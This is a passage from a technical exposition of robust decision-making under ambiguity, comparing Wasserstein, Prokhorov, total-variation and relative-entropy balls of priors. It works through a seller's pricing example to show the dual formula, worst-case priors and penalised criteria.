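The decision in this example is artificial, and ordinary decisions may have robust guarantees. Suppose that under the bell-shaped curve the valuation is at least p with probability S, where S is greater than r. Over the total variation ball, a price of p guarantees p(S − r) dollars. Every prior in the ball puts probability at least S − r on valuations strictly above p, and buyers with those valuations still buy after a small enough shift, so this guarantee is robust. But the ball isn't globally robust, so a seller who uses total variation has to check each guarantee separately.

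### Relative entropy: convex, but infinite for new states

The relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, of a prior μ with respect to a reference prior ν is

R(μ‖ν) = Σ μ(θ) ln(μ(θ)/ν(θ))

when there are finitely many states. It is infinite if μ gives positive probability to a state where ν gives none. Relative entropy is not a metric, since swapping μ and ν usually changes its value. But it is jointly convex in the two priors, as Kuhn and colleagues show by writing it as a supremum of convex functions. The proof of richness therefore fails for the same reason as under total variation.

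A relative-entropy ball around the point mass at 10 contains only that point mass, whatever its radius. If the reference prior puts half its probability on 0 and half on 10, the ball contains other priors, but only ones that use the same two valuations. With a radius of 0.02, the probability of 10 can fall to about 0.4, so a price of 10 guarantees expected revenue of about 4 dollars. If the upper valuation moved to 9.99, that price would earn nothing, but the ball excludes this prior however large its radius.

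With a smooth reference prior, every prior in the ball gives probability zero to the rounded valuations. The artificial decision above then guarantees a payoff of 1 over the ball but yields a payoff of 0 under the rounded priors. Ball and Kattwinkel show that relative-entropy balls always fail in this way if no state is isolated.

One can also reverse the arguments of the divergence and require R(ν‖μ) ≤ r, where ν is still the reference prior. Kuhn and colleagues call the resulting set of priors a likelihood ambiguity set. Priors in this set can put probability on new states, but this doesn't solve the seller's problem. If ν is the point mass at 10, then R(ν‖μ) is −ln μ({10}), so the set consists of the priors that give exactly 10 a probability of at least e^(−r). With r = 0.105, that is almost exactly the total variation ball of radius 0.1.

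Relative entropy has advantages in other respects, which a later section takes up.

### The Prokhorov metric: weak but not convex

The Prokhorov metric, which the Soviet mathematician Yuri Prokhorov introduced in 1956, uses one number to limit both the size of a shift in the states and the share of probability exempt from that limit. For an event A, let A^ε be the set of states within distance ε of A. Then

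P(μ, ν) = inf { ε : μ(A) ≤ ν(A^ε) + ε and ν(A) ≤ μ(A^ε) + ε for every event A }.

Equivalently, the Prokhorov distance between two priors is at most r when some coupling moves no more than a share r of the probability by more than r. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) studies prediction intervals for data that differ from the data used to calibrate them. It shows that every prior in a Lévy-Prokhorov ball with parameters ε and ρ can be reached in two steps. First, all the probability may move by up to ε, and then a share ρ may move anywhere. Setting ε and ρ both equal to r gives the Prokhorov ball. The two steps match the two kinds of error that Hampel distinguished, local inaccuracies and gross errors, so this metric suits a seller who worries about both.

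The point mass at x has only one coupling with any other prior, so the ball of radius r around it contains exactly the priors that give probability at least 1 − r to states within r of x. If a seller believes that the valuation is 10 and chooses a radius of 0.1, the ball contains the priors under which the valuation is between 9.90 and 10.10 with probability at least 0.9.

The point mass at 9.90 is in this ball. The point masses at 9.89, 9.899, 9.8999 and so on are outside it but converge to the point mass at 9.90. Their distances from the centre are 0.11, 0.101, 0.1001 and so on, which tend to 0.1, so the weak property holds. Convexity fails. If we mix the point mass at 9.899 half and half with the point mass at 10, the distance from the centre remains 0.101, because half of the probability is still more than 0.1 away. The mixture is inside the ball only if at least nine tenths of its weight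 is on the centre.

Suppose a share t of a point mass moves a distance s. The Wasserstein distance between the original and new distributions is ts, while the Prokhorov distance is the smaller of t and s. If s is smaller, reducing t does not change the Prokhorov distance until t falls below s.

The October 2024 version of *Robust Robustness* listed Prokhorov balls among the globally robust sets. In the 2025 version, Ball and Kattwinkel instead note that the Prokhorov metric is not convex and that some Prokhorov balls are not globally robust.

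Some guarantees over a Prokhorov ball are still robust after the correction. Bergemann and Schlag use these balls in their model of robust pricing. If the model distribution at the centre has a density, a price of p guarantees p[S(p + r) − r] over a ball of radius r, where S(v) is the model probability that the valuation is at least v and the bracketed difference is assumed to be positive. This guarantee changes continuously with r because S has no jumps. A prior that is close to the ball in the weak topology lies in a slightly larger Prokhorov ball, so the price earns nearly as much there, and its guarantee is robust. A posted price's guarantee can be fragile only if the model distribution has a point mass at exactly p + r, as when a seller is certain that the valuation is 10 and charges 9.90 with r = 0.10.

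### Three balls around a valuation of 10

Suppose the seller is certain of 10, chooses a radius of 0.1 and posts a fixed price. The table gives the guaranteed revenue, in dollars, from three prices under each metric.

| Price | Total variation | Prokhorov | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.00 | 9.00, not robust | 0 | 0 |
| 9.90 | 8.91 | 8.91, not robust | 0 |
| 9.00 | 8.10 | 8.10 | 8.10 |

The maxmin price for each ball is the price with the highest guarantee in its column, which is 10 under total variation, 9.90 under Prokhorov and 9 under Wasserstein.

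Under both total variation and Prokhorov, nature can move a tenth of the probability to 0, so any price the remaining buyers will pay guarantees revenue of nine tenths of that price. Those buyers value the item at exactly 10 under total variation, but may all value it at only 9.90 under Prokhorov. The seller charges the highest price they are certain to pay, 10 or 9.90 respectively, and revenue falls to 0 if they value the item a cent less.

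Under the Wasserstein distance, the farther the price is below 10, the more of its budget Nature uses to move a buyer just below the price. At a price of 9, which the next section derives, Nature can move only about a tenth of the probability that far, leaving revenue of 8.10 dollars. Revenue falls only slightly just outside the ball, where a prior at distance 0.11 yields at least 8.01 dollars.

All three metrics thus give the same guarantee at a price of 9. Only total variation and Prokhorov guarantee the seller more at a higher price, and those additional guarantees depend on the seller knowing exactly where the other buyers' valuations stop.

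Changing the Prokhorov radius doesn't remove the problem. With a radius of 0.2, the best price is 9.80, which guarantees 7.84 dollars but earns nothing from a buyer whose valuation is 9.79. Setting separate limits on distance and probability, as *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) does, doesn't remove it either. If all valuations can fall by up to 50 cents and a tenth of the probability can move anywhere, the best price is 9.50, which guarantees 8.55 dollars but earns nothing if the valuation is 9.49.

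The seller could instead keep one of these metrics and charge slightly less than the maxmin price. Under Prokhorov with a radius of 0.1, a price of $9.89 has a robust guarantee of about $8.90, less than one cent below the maximum. But this price allows for an error of only one more cent, and nothing in the metric justifies allowing for more.

The three balls also represent different amounts of doubt, even though each has radius 0.1. For total variation, 0.1 is a probability. For Wasserstein, it is an average shift of 10 cents, which excludes the prior with a one-in-ten chance of a zero valuation. For Prokhorov, it is both a probability and a distance in dollars, so measuring valuations in cents changes which priors a Prokhorov ball can contain, even if the seller adjusts the radius. The lower guarantee under Wasserstein therefore isn't evidence that this metric is always more cautious.

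### Convexity is sufficient but not necessary

The Wasserstein distance of order 2 is not convex, but its neighbourhoods are rich if the ground metric is bounded. More generally, the p-th power of the order-p distance is convex, and the proof needs only a small change. If μₙ is within r + eₙ of ζₙ, mixing it with a share αₙ of ζₙ gives

W_p(νₙ, ζₙ)^p ≤ (1 − αₙ)(r + eₙ)^p.

The right-hand side equals r^p when αₙ = 1 − (r/(r + eₙ))^p. This share still tends to zero as eₙ does, so the neighbourhood is rich.

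The mixture needs a larger share of the centre for Wasserstein distances of higher order. To bring a prior at distance 0.11 within a radius of 0.1, a 9% share is enough for order 1, but order 2 can require 17% and order 10 can require 61%. In the limit, the infinite-order distance is the farthest that any probability has to move. Mixing with the centre reduces this distance only if it replaces all of the probability that has to move that far. Around a valuation of 10, the infinite-order ball of radius 0.1 contains every prior under which the valuation is certain to be between 9.90 and 10.10. A price of 9.90 guarantees revenue of 9.90 over this set, but would earn nothing if the valuation were 9.89.

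The order-p balls around a single prior are convex, but the proof requires more than that, as the Prokhorov metric shows. Its balls around a single prior are convex too, because if two couplings each move at most a share r of the probability by more than r, so does any mixture of them. Convexity ensures that a prior in the ball stays there when mixed with the centre, but richness also requires that mixing in a small amount of the centre bring nearby priors into the ball.

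### Moment sets

Sets other than neighbourhoods can also be rich. A moment set contains all priors under which the averages of one or more functions of the state lie in given ranges. One example is the set of priors with a mean of 5. Scarf's inventory problem uses another, the set of priors with a given mean and variance. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that moment sets are rich if the functions are continuous and the required averages are not at the edge of what is possible.

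The proof again mixes a nearby prior with a small amount of another prior, but chooses the latter to correct the averages. Suppose the nearby prior has average x, the target is y, and averages up to δ beyond y are possible. Choose a prior whose average is on the opposite side of y from x, at distance δ from y, and give it weight

α = |y − x|/(δ + |y − x|).

The mixture then has an average of exactly y. For example, if the mean is 4.995 instead of 5 and δ is 1, the mixture puts a weight of about 0.5% on a prior with mean 6. This weight tends to zero as x approaches y. If g is unbounded, a few remote states can keep the averages from converging, as in the insurer's case, so Ball and Kattwinkel first correct the probability of those states.

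The condition about the edge excludes other kinds of sets that could be written as restrictions on an average. For example, (v − 10)² is a continuous function of the valuation v, but requiring its average to be at most 0 leaves only the point mass at 10. No prior gives it a negative average that could offset a small positive one. Requiring the average to be at most 0.01 avoids this problem because the range then includes averages away from the edge. The resulting set is the order-2 Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 around the point mass at 10, since the squared distance from a point mass is the average squared distance from its state.

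Continuity is also essential. The median condition is equivalent to a requirement on the averages of two functions that jump at 10, the indicator that a valuation is at most 10 and the indicator that it is at least 10. These averages can change by one half when a valuation moves by a cent.

Ball and Kattwinkel identify several other common sets that are not globally robust:

- Sets that fix one or more quantiles fail when the states form an interval.
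- Sets that require an event to have a probability in some range fail when the states form a connected space, such as a line. A seller who rules out valuations above 10 uses such a set.
- Moment sets that also rule out some states fail under the same condition. Adding a maximum valuation to a known mean can therefore destroy richness.
- Sets that fix the separate distribution of each component of the state, such as a buyer's valuation for each of several goods, fail when no value of any component is isolated.

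The theorem places no condition on C, so the neighbourhood of any of these sets in a weak, convex metric is rich, however small its radius.

### When the states are discrete

If every state is isolated, each of these sets is globally robust, because weak convergence is then the same as convergence in total variation and so every ambiguity set is rich. For example, a seller who is sure that the valuation is exactly 0 or exactly 10 dollars can use the total variation ball of radius 0.1 around the point mass at 10 and rely on the guarantee of 9 dollars.

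This is reasonable when the states are, for example, the possible winners of an election, which the decision-maker can tell apart without difficulty.

Some problems have both kinds of state. Suppose a buyer may not turn up, and this state is isolated from the states in which the buyer comes with some valuation. Suppose also that the seller is certain the buyer will not come. Any sequence of priors that converges to this belief must eventually put nearly all its probability on that state. The belief is therefore a rich set by itself, whereas certainty that the buyer will come with a valuation of 10 is not.

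## How is the worst prior in a Wasserstein neighbourhood found?

A Wasserstein neighbourhood contains infinitely many priors, including some that put probability on states the reference prior rules out. A decision's guarantee is its lowest expected payoff over all these priors. A duality theorem reduces the search for this payoff to the choice of a single number.

### The dual formula

Most of the literature works with losses, which are payoffs with the sign reversed. Let ν be the reference prior, r the radius, and ℓ(x) the loss from a fixed decision in state x. For r > 0, the worst expected loss is

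sup { E_μ[ℓ] : W(μ, ν) ≤ r } = min over k ≥ 0 of { kr + E_ν[ sup_y ( ℓ(y) − k d(x, y) ) ] }.

On the right-hand side, x is a state drawn from the reference prior, y is the state to which Nature moves it, and k is the penalty per unit of distance moved.

The same formula in terms of the payoff u gives the guarantee as

max over k ≥ 0 of { E_ν[ inf_y ( u(y) + k d(x, y) ) ] − kr }.

If the infimum over y is finite, it is the largest function with Lipschitz constant k that never exceeds u. So one can compute the guarantee by replacing the payoff u with this less steep function, averaging it under the reference prior alone, and subtracting kr.

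### Deriving it with a Lagrange multiplier

Choosing a prior within distance r of ν means choosing a coupling that moves probability from points x, distributed according to ν, to points y, with the average of d(x, y) at most r. Finding the worst prior therefore means maximising the average of ℓ(y) over these couplings.

The limit r on average distance can be replaced with a penalty. Probability may then move any distance, but we subtract k times the average distance from the expected loss and add kr, where k ≥ 0. For any plan within the original limit, the amount subtracted is at most kr, so the penalised loss is at least the expected loss. The supremum of the penalised loss over all plans is therefore an upper bound on the worst expected loss, for every k ≥ 0.

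This problem is much easier because the moves from different states no longer share a budget. For each x, Nature picks the y that maximises ℓ(y) − k d(x, y). Averaging these maxima over x and adding the refund gives the expression in braces in the first formula.

It remains to show that some charge makes the bound exact. Let V(s) be the worst expected loss at radius s. Mixing a prior at radius s₁ with one at radius s₂ gives a prior within the corresponding average radius, because the Wasserstein distance is convex. The expected loss of the mixture is the average of the two losses, so V is a concave function. If V is finite, there is a straight line that touches it at r and never lies below it:

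V(s) ≤ V(r) + k(s − r) for every s ≥ 0.

We take the slope k of this line as the charge. A plan with average distance s then gives Nature at most V(s) − ks + kr, which is at most V(r) by the inequality. The upper bound therefore equals V(r). If V is infinite, both sides of the dual formula are infinite.

The slope k also measures how sensitive the guarantee is to the radius. If k is 9, for example, a small increase in the radius lowers the guarantee by about nine times that increase.

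### When the two sides are equal

The argument needs a positive radius, because a concave function can jump at an endpoint of its domain. If the seller is certain that the valuation is 10 dollars and sets a price of 10 dollars, the revenue is 10 dollars at r = 0. The dual formula gives 0, because a valuation just below 10 dollars loses the sale and incurs almost no penalty, however large the penalty per unit of distance.

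In the theorem, Kuhn and colleagues assume that r > 0, that the expected loss under the reference prior is not minus infinity, and that the loss is upper semicontinuous, meaning that the payoff is lower semicontinuous. Revenue from a posted price violates the last condition. But they add that the step in which Nature chooses a separate y for each x remains valid without this condition, so the formula also covers posted prices.

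Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, derived the formula for the order-1 distance and a reference prior that gives equal probability to finitely many data points. Their theorem assumes that the loss is the largest of finitely many concave functions. This assumption also makes the two sides of the formula equal at a radius of zero. Blanchet and Murthy (2019) and Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, allowed any reference prior on a very general class of state spaces, and other costs of moving probability. Kuhn and colleagues credit the short proof by concavity to Zhang, Yang and Gao.

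For the Wasserstein distance of order p, d(x, y)^p replaces d(x, y) and kr^p replaces kr. The rest of the argument is the same because the p-th power of this Wasserstein distance is convex.

### The best price for a seller who believes the valuation is 10

Let the reference prior be the point mass at 10, and suppose the seller charges a price p below 10. Nature can prevent a sale only by moving the valuation below p, a distance of more than 10 − p. With an average distance of at most r, Nature can do this to a share of the probability that is less than r/(10 − p). It can come as close to this share as it likes by choosing valuations just below p. The guarantee is therefore

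p (1 − r/(10 − p)),

or 0 if r is at least 10 − p.

The dual formula gives the same answer. From a valuation of 10, Nature can stay put and leave the seller with p, or move just below p and pay k(10 − p). The formula becomes

max over k ≥ 0 of { min( p, k(10 − p) ) − kr }.

If r is less than 10 − p, the best charge is k = p/(10 − p), at which Nature is indifferent. Substituting it gives the guarantee above. At a price of 9, the charge is also 9.

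To find the best price, let m = 10 − p be the discount from 10. The guarantee is then

10 + r − (m + 10r/m).

The two terms in brackets have a constant product, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives m = √(10r), and hence

best fixed price = 10 − √(10r), with guarantee 10 + r − 2√(10r).

For r = 0.1, the seller should charge 9 dollars, which guarantees 8.10. For r = 0.4, the best price is 8 dollars and the guarantee is 6.40.

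Because of the square root, a small allowance for error lowers the best price and the guarantee by much more than the allowance itself. If the seller allows for an average error of a tenth of a cent, the best price is ten cents below 10 and the guarantee is about twenty cents below 10.

A seller who can choose the price at random may do better, because average revenue then falls gradually as the valuation falls. Suppose r is 0.1 and the seller draws the price from a density proportional to 1/p between 8.62 and 10. A buyer who values the item at 10 dollars then pays 9.29 dollars on average. This average drops by at most 6.73 dollars for each dollar the valuation falls. An average fall of 10 cents therefore costs the seller at most 67 cents, so the guarantee is 8.62 dollars.

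The same method works for other radii r. The lowest price a, which is also the guarantee, solves a(1 + ln(10/a)) = 10 − r.

| Radius | Best fixed price | Guarantee from the fixed price | Guarantee from the random price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.90 | 9.80 | 9.86 |
| 0.1 | 9.00 | 8.10 | 8.62 |
| 0.4 | 8.00 | 6.40 | 7.31 |

### The Lipschitz bound

For a payoff with Lipschitz constant L, a charge of k = L in the dual formula gives the bound that already followed from Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality:

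guarantee ≥ E_ν[u] − Lr.

This bound also limits how much expected payoff can be lost by optimising under the wrong prior. Suppose that every available decision has a payoff with Lipschitz constant L, that the decision-maker picks the best decision under ν, and that the true prior μ is within distance r of ν. Replacing ν with μ lowers the expected payoff of the chosen decision by at most Lr and raises that of any other decision by at most Lr. No other decision was better under ν, so none is better under μ by more than 2Lr.

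Suppose a shop must order stock before it knows demand, and sells each unit for 10 dollars. For any given order, one more unit of demand adds at most 10 dollars to profit. If the shop's forecast is within Wasserstein distance one of the true distribution of demand, ordering for the forecast costs the shop at most 20 dollars compared with the best order.

The bound Lr is exact when Nature can use its whole budget on moves that lower the payoff at the maximum rate. A broker who receives 5% of the valuation loses 5 cents for every dollar the valuation falls, whatever its starting value. A radius of 0.1 around the point mass at 10 therefore lowers the broker's guaranteed income from 50 cents to 49.5 cents. The bound stops being exact if r exceeds 10, because valuations cannot fall below 0.

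The bound is also exact for a convex, piecewise linear loss when the state can be any real number. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's formula for such losses then reduces to the average loss over the data plus r times the steepest slope. Approaching this value may require moving probability to very distant states. Suppose an insurance policy pays the part of a claim above a deductible of 1 dollar, the reference prior puts probability 1 on no claim, and the radius is 1. A claim of 10 dollars with probability 1/10 costs the insurer 90 cents on average, and a claim of 1,000 dollars with probability 1/1,000 costs 99.9 cents. The expected cost approaches the bound of 1 dollar as the claim grows. If no claim can exceed 10 dollars, the worst expected cost is 90 cents, so the bound is too pessimistic.

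### Losses that grow faster than distance

If the loss grows faster than the distance, a Wasserstein neighbourhood of any positive radius can have an infinite worst-case expected loss. Suppose the original prior puts all its probability on 10, the forecast is 10, and the loss is the squared error. Moving probability 0.1/n from 10 to 10 + n gives a prior at distance 0.1 from the original, so it lies within a neighbourhood of radius 0.1. Its expected loss is 0.1n, which grows without limit as n increases. The dual formula also gives an infinite value, because n² − kn has no upper bound in n for any multiplier k.

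A higher order removes the difficulty in this case. An order-2 ball limits the average squared distance, so with a radius of 0.1 the forecaster's worst expected loss is 0.01. The seller doesn't need a higher order, because revenue is bounded, but the order still affects the price. Under order 2 with the same radius, the guarantee at price p is p(1 − 0.01/(10 − p)²). The best fixed price rises from 9 to about 9.42, with a guarantee of 9.14, because long moves count for more against the limit on Nature.

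Carassus and Wiesel (2024), in *Strategies with Minimal Norm Are Optimal for Expected Utility Maximization*, face the same issue for an investor with concave utility whose returns can take any value. The ambiguity set is a ball of order p. They require that utility fall no faster than the p-th power of losses, and show that the problem is ill-posed otherwise. This is partly because the ball contains mixtures of the reference prior with a point mass at any return, however remote, as long as the weight on that return shrinks in inverse proportion to the p-th power of its distance.

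If utility falls exponentially with losses, as economists often assume, then every portfolio with a risky position has a worst-case expected utility of minus infinity, for any finite order and any radius. This is because the permitted probability of a loss shrinks like a power of its size, while the disutility grows exponentially.

A decision-maker can avoid this by ruling out extreme states, but the guarantee then depends on the limit chosen. If the forecaster rules out errors above 100, the worst expected loss under order 1 is 10, and doubling the limit doubles that loss.

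### How many states a worst prior needs

Suppose the reference prior puts its probability on N states, such as past valuations. If a worst prior exists, then some worst prior uses at most N + 1 states. To form it, Nature moves the probability at each reference state to a single destination, except that it may split the probability at one reference state between two destinations.

This follows from a standard fact about linear programs. When there are finitely many possible destinations, nature chooses how much probability to send from each reference state to each destination, subject to N constraints on the amounts leaving the reference states and one constraint on the average distance. A linear program with N + 1 such constraints has an optimal solution in which at most N + 1 of the amounts are positive. Each reference state needs at least one positive amount, so at most one state can have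 its probability split between two destinations. The same count applies with infinitely many destinations, because finitely many are enough to reproduce the average distance and average payoff of any plan.

For example, suppose a seller charges 9 dollars and the reference prior puts half its probability on a valuation of 10 and half on 12. To prevent a sale, Nature must move probability a distance of just over 1 from a valuation of 10, or just over 3 from 12, so it starts with the probability at 10. With a radius of 0.1, it moves a tenth of the total probability from 10 to just below 9 and leaves the rest in place. The guarantee falls by 9 dollars per unit of radius until the radius reaches 0.5, when no probability remains at 10. It then falls by 3 dollars per unit and reaches 0 at a radius of 2.

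If the reference prior has a density, Nature again starts with the buyers whose valuations are just above the price. Suppose valuations are uniform between 9 and 11 and the price is 9. If Nature moves every valuation between 9 and 9 + s to just below 9, the average distance moved, taken over all buyers, is s²/4, and the seller loses a share s/2 of the sales. With a radius of 0.01, Nature can therefore remove a tenth of the sales and reduce the guarantee from 9 dollars to 8.10. If all buyers valued the item at 10, the same loss would require a radius ten times as large.

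Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn construct worst priors for a loss that is the largest of K concave functions. They use up to K destinations for each reference state, one for each function. This can be many more states than necessary, but the convex program that produces them also gives the size of each move. Analysts can use the resulting priors to stress-test a proposed decision.

### Weak compactness and the existence of a worst prior

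A worst prior does not always exist, as two of the examples above show. At a fixed price of 9, Nature must choose a valuation strictly below 9, and it can always do slightly better with one closer to 9. With the insurance policy, Nature can always do slightly better with a larger and less likely claim. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use a loss like the one in the insurance example to prove that sometimes no prior attains the supremum.

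The existence of a worst prior usually follows from a compactness argument. A set of priors is weakly compact if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges weakly to a prior in the set. Kuhn and colleagues prove that Wasserstein balls of any order p ≥ 1 are weakly compact when the states form a closed subset of a finite-dimensional space, the ground metric comes from a norm, and the p-th power of the distance from 0 has a finite average under the reference prior.

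The proof has two parts. First, the radius limits how much probability a prior in the ball can put on remote states. In the ball of radius 0.1 around the point mass at 10, for example, no prior can put more than 1% of its probability on valuations more than 10 dollars away, because the average distance would exceed 0.1. Second, the limit of a weakly convergent sequence of priors in the ball is also in the ball, because the Wasserstein distance cannot jump upwards in the limit. Prokhorov's theorem then implies that the ball is weakly compact.

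If the states are unbounded, the ground metric must have no cap for the ball to be weakly compact. With a cap of 1 and a radius of 0.1, Nature can move a tenth of the probability to 10 + n for each n, and no subsequence of these priors converges. Capping the distance makes the metric weak, as an earlier section explained, but the ball is then not compact. Total variation balls of radius between 0 and 1 are not compact either. Relative-entropy balls, by contrast, are always weakly compact, as Kuhn and colleagues show. If the states form a compact set, such as valuations between 0 and 100, the set of all priors is weakly compact and so is every closed neighbourhood.

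If the ball is weakly compact and the payoff is lower semicontinuous and bounded below, a worst prior exists. A sequence of priors whose expected payoffs approach the guarantee has a convergent subsequence, and lower semicontinuity ensures that the expected payoff at the limit is no higher than the guarantee. The payoff from a posted price is lower semicontinuous only if an indifferent buyer walks away. In that case, at a price of 9, Nature could put probability 0.1 on exactly 9, and this would be a worst prior with the same guarantee of 8.10. The existence result does not cover the insurance policy, because the insurer's payoff has no lower bound.

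### From a worst prior to a saddle point

A saddle point requires a prior that is worst for the chosen decision and a decision that is best under that prior. Sion's minimax theorem (1958) gives sufficient conditions for the optimal expected payoff to be the same whether the decision or the prior is chosen first. The ambiguity set must be convex and weakly compact, the decisions must form a convex set, and the expected payoff must be lower semicontinuous in the prior and concave and upper semicontinuous in the decision. If some decision also attains the highest guaranteed expected payoff, it forms a saddle point with any prior in the set that minimises the highest achievable expected payoff. Wasserstein balls of every order around a single prior are convex, so the remaining conditions concern the decisions and their payoffs.

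Fixed prices do not meet these conditions. With a radius of 0.1, the seller's best fixed price guarantees 8.10 dollars. But if Nature had to choose its prior first, the seller could always respond with a fixed price that earns at least 8.62 dollars. The 52-cent difference means there is no saddle point in fixed prices.

Random prices close the gap. The following prior is Nature's best choice: for every p between 8.62 and 10, the valuation is at least p with probability 8.62/p. This leaves 86.2% of the probability at exactly 10 and spreads the rest between 8.62 and 10. Every price in that range earns 8.62 dollars, and no other price earns more. The prior's distance from the point mass at 10 is the area

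∫ (1 − 8.62/p) dp from 8.62 to 10 = 1.38 − 8.62 ln(10/8.62) ≈ 0.10,

so it lies on the edge of the ball. Since no price earns more than 8.62 under this prior, no random price can guarantee more. The random price from the pricing example guarantees exactly this amount, so it forms a saddle point with Nature's prior.

### Which problems a computer can solve

The dual formula helps with computation because it replaces Nature's maximisation with a minimisation over k. A decision-maker who wants the lowest worst-case loss can then minimise over the decision and k together. If the loss is a convex function of the decision in every state, this joint problem is convex, so any local minimum is a global one.

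The average over the reference prior can be a difficult integral when the state has many components, but using past data as the reference prior turns it into a finite sum. Nature's best destination y from each data point x is the one that maximises ℓ(y) − k d(x, y). Finding it is easy on a line, but in many dimensions this function may have many local maxima. Before Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's work, the leading method relied on global optimisation, which was slow and could miss the true worst case.

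They show that the whole problem becomes a finite convex program if the states form a closed convex set and the loss is the largest of finitely many concave functions. Under mild conditions, it becomes a linear program when straight edges bound the set of states, the ground metric adds up the absolute differences between components (or takes the largest of them), and the loss belongs to one of these classes:

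- The loss is the largest or the smallest of several linear functions, possibly with constants added. An insurance payment above a deductible is an example.
- The loss is 1 if the state falls in a closed region with straight edges, or outside an open one, and 0 otherwise. The expected loss is then the probability of an event such as the failure of a safety limit.
- The loss is the optimal cost of a second decision that someone makes after learning the state, if that later problem is itself a linear program. The state may affect either the costs or the constraints of that program.

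The size of these programs grows with the number of data points times the number of pieces in the loss. With 1,000 data points and a loss made of five linear functions, there are 5,000 combinations, a small problem for current software. Only the charge k and the decision connect the data points, so a computer can handle many of them in parallel. The third class can be much harder when the state affects the constraints, because the loss then has one piece for each corner of a polyhedron, and the number of corners can grow exponentially.

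The seller's problem can be solved without these methods, even with a large set of past valuations. For each price, one sorts the valuations at or above it and lets Nature remove them, starting with those closest to the price, until the budget runs out. The seller chooses only one price, so a search over a fine grid is enough. The second class of linear programs gives the same guarantee, because whether an indifferent buyer buys makes no difference when the radius is positive.

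Restrictions on the form of the priors can make the problem hard again. Suppose a seller faces 100 buyers and believes their valuations are independent draws from one unknown distribution. A Wasserstein ball around the joint distribution of all 100 valuations also contains priors under which the valuations are correlated, and Nature will use them if they hurt the seller. Excluding these priors leaves a set that is not convex, because mixing two distributions with independent valuations usually produces correlated ones. The proof of the dual formula depends on mixing, so it no longer applies. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (2025) studies such restricted neighbourhoods.

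## How do optimal decisions change when a set of priors is enlarged?

Adding priors to an ambiguity set lowers some decisions' guarantees much more than others, so the maxmin rule may pick a different decision. Ball and Kattwinkel use this effect to replace maxmin decisions whose guarantees are not robust. In pricing problems, the new prices are usually lower and often random.

### Checking the guarantee and enlarging the set

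Suppose the decision-maker has already chosen an ambiguity set Π. Ball and Kattwinkel propose the following procedure:

1. Find the maxmin decision for Π. If Π is globally robust, keep this decision.
2. Otherwise, check whether the decision's guarantee is robust. If it is, keep the decision.
3. If it is not, choose a weak, convex metric D and a positive radius r, and find the maxmin decision for the neighbourhood N_D(Π, r).

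The new guarantee is always robust because neighbourhoods in such a metric are rich. The radius represents how wrong the decision-maker fears the original set of priors may be.

Take the seller who knows only that the median valuation is 10, and whose guarantee of 5 dollars is not robust. Now add all priors within Wasserstein distance r of the original set. Nature's best plan is to start with half the probability on 0 and half on 10, and to move buyers from 10 to just below the price. A fixed price p therefore guarantees

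p (1/2 − r/(10 − p)).

With a radius of 0.1, the best fixed price is 8.59 dollars, which guarantees 3.69. As the radius shrinks to zero, the price returns to 10 and the guarantee to 5. The enlarged problem has a best price, unlike the original problem restricted to robust guarantees.

### Why not discard decisions with fragile guarantees?

As noted earlier, a rule that keeps the original set and considers only decisions with robust guarantees can select a dominated one.

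Suppose someone is certain that a valuation is 10 and must choose between two contracts. The first pays 10 dollars if the valuation is at least 10, and 2 dollars otherwise. The second always pays 1 dollar. The first contract's guarantee of 10 is not robust, because the payment drops to 2 at a valuation of 9.99. The second contract's guarantee of 1 is robust, so the rule selects it, even though the first contract pays more at every valuation.

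Enlarging the set avoids this mistake. Over any neighbourhood, the first contract guarantees at least 2 dollars and the second guarantees 1, so the maxmin rule picks the first.

### A penalty in place of a boundary

The neighbourhood still has a sharp boundary, beyond which priors do not count. But Ball and Kattwinkel prove that, if the original set Π is convex, the same decision is also optimal under a criterion with no such boundary. For some number k ≥ 0, it maximises

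inf { E_μ[u(x, θ)] + k D(μ, Π) : μ any prior },

where D(μ, Π) is the distance from μ to the set Π. This criterion takes every prior into account, but adds a penalty for Nature that grows in proportion to the prior's distance from Π.

To prove this, let x* be the maxmin decision for the neighbourhood of radius r, and let V(s) be its guarantee over the neighbourhood of radius s. Since Π and D are convex, V is a convex function of the radius, and it never increases. Some straight line with slope −k therefore touches V at r and lies on or below it everywhere:

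V(s) ≥ V(r) − k(s − r) for every s ≥ 0.

Under a prior at distance s from Π, the expected payoff of x* is at least V(s). Adding the penalty ks gives at least V(r) + kr, so x* scores at least that much on the new criterion.

No other decision x can score more than x*. The penalty is at most kr within the neighbourhood of radius r, so the score of x is at most the guarantee of x over that neighbourhood plus kr. That guarantee is at most V(r), because x* is the maxmin decision.

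As in the dual formula, the multiplier k is the rate at which the guarantee falls as the radius grows. It also limits the damage outside the original set. If x* scores v on the new criterion, then for every prior μ,

E_μ[u(x*, θ)] ≥ v − k D(μ, Π).

For the seller who believes the valuation is 10, the best fixed price under a Wasserstein radius of 0.1 is 9 dollars, and k is 9. The score is 8.10 + 9 × 0.1 = 9, so this price earns at least 9 − 9W dollars under any prior at Wasserstein distance W from the point mass at 10. The bound reaches 0 at a distance of 1, and the price earns nothing under a point mass just below 9, which is at a distance of just over 1.

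A larger k means the seller takes distant priors less seriously. For the best fixed price, k equals √(10/r) − 1, where r is the radius, so k is 4 for a radius of 0.4 and 99 for a radius of 0.001.

The penalised criterion is one of the "variational preferences" that Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini derived from axioms in 2006. In general, the penalty can be any convex function of the prior and doesn't require a notion of closeness between states. Ball and Kattwinkel's penalty depends on the distances between states through D.

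### Setting a target instead of a radius

*From Optimization to Satisficing* starts from the same inequality but has the seller choose a revenue target instead of a radius. The seller then looks for the policy with the smallest k such that expected revenue is at least the target minus kW under every prior. The target cannot exceed the best expected revenue under the reference prior, because W is zero there.

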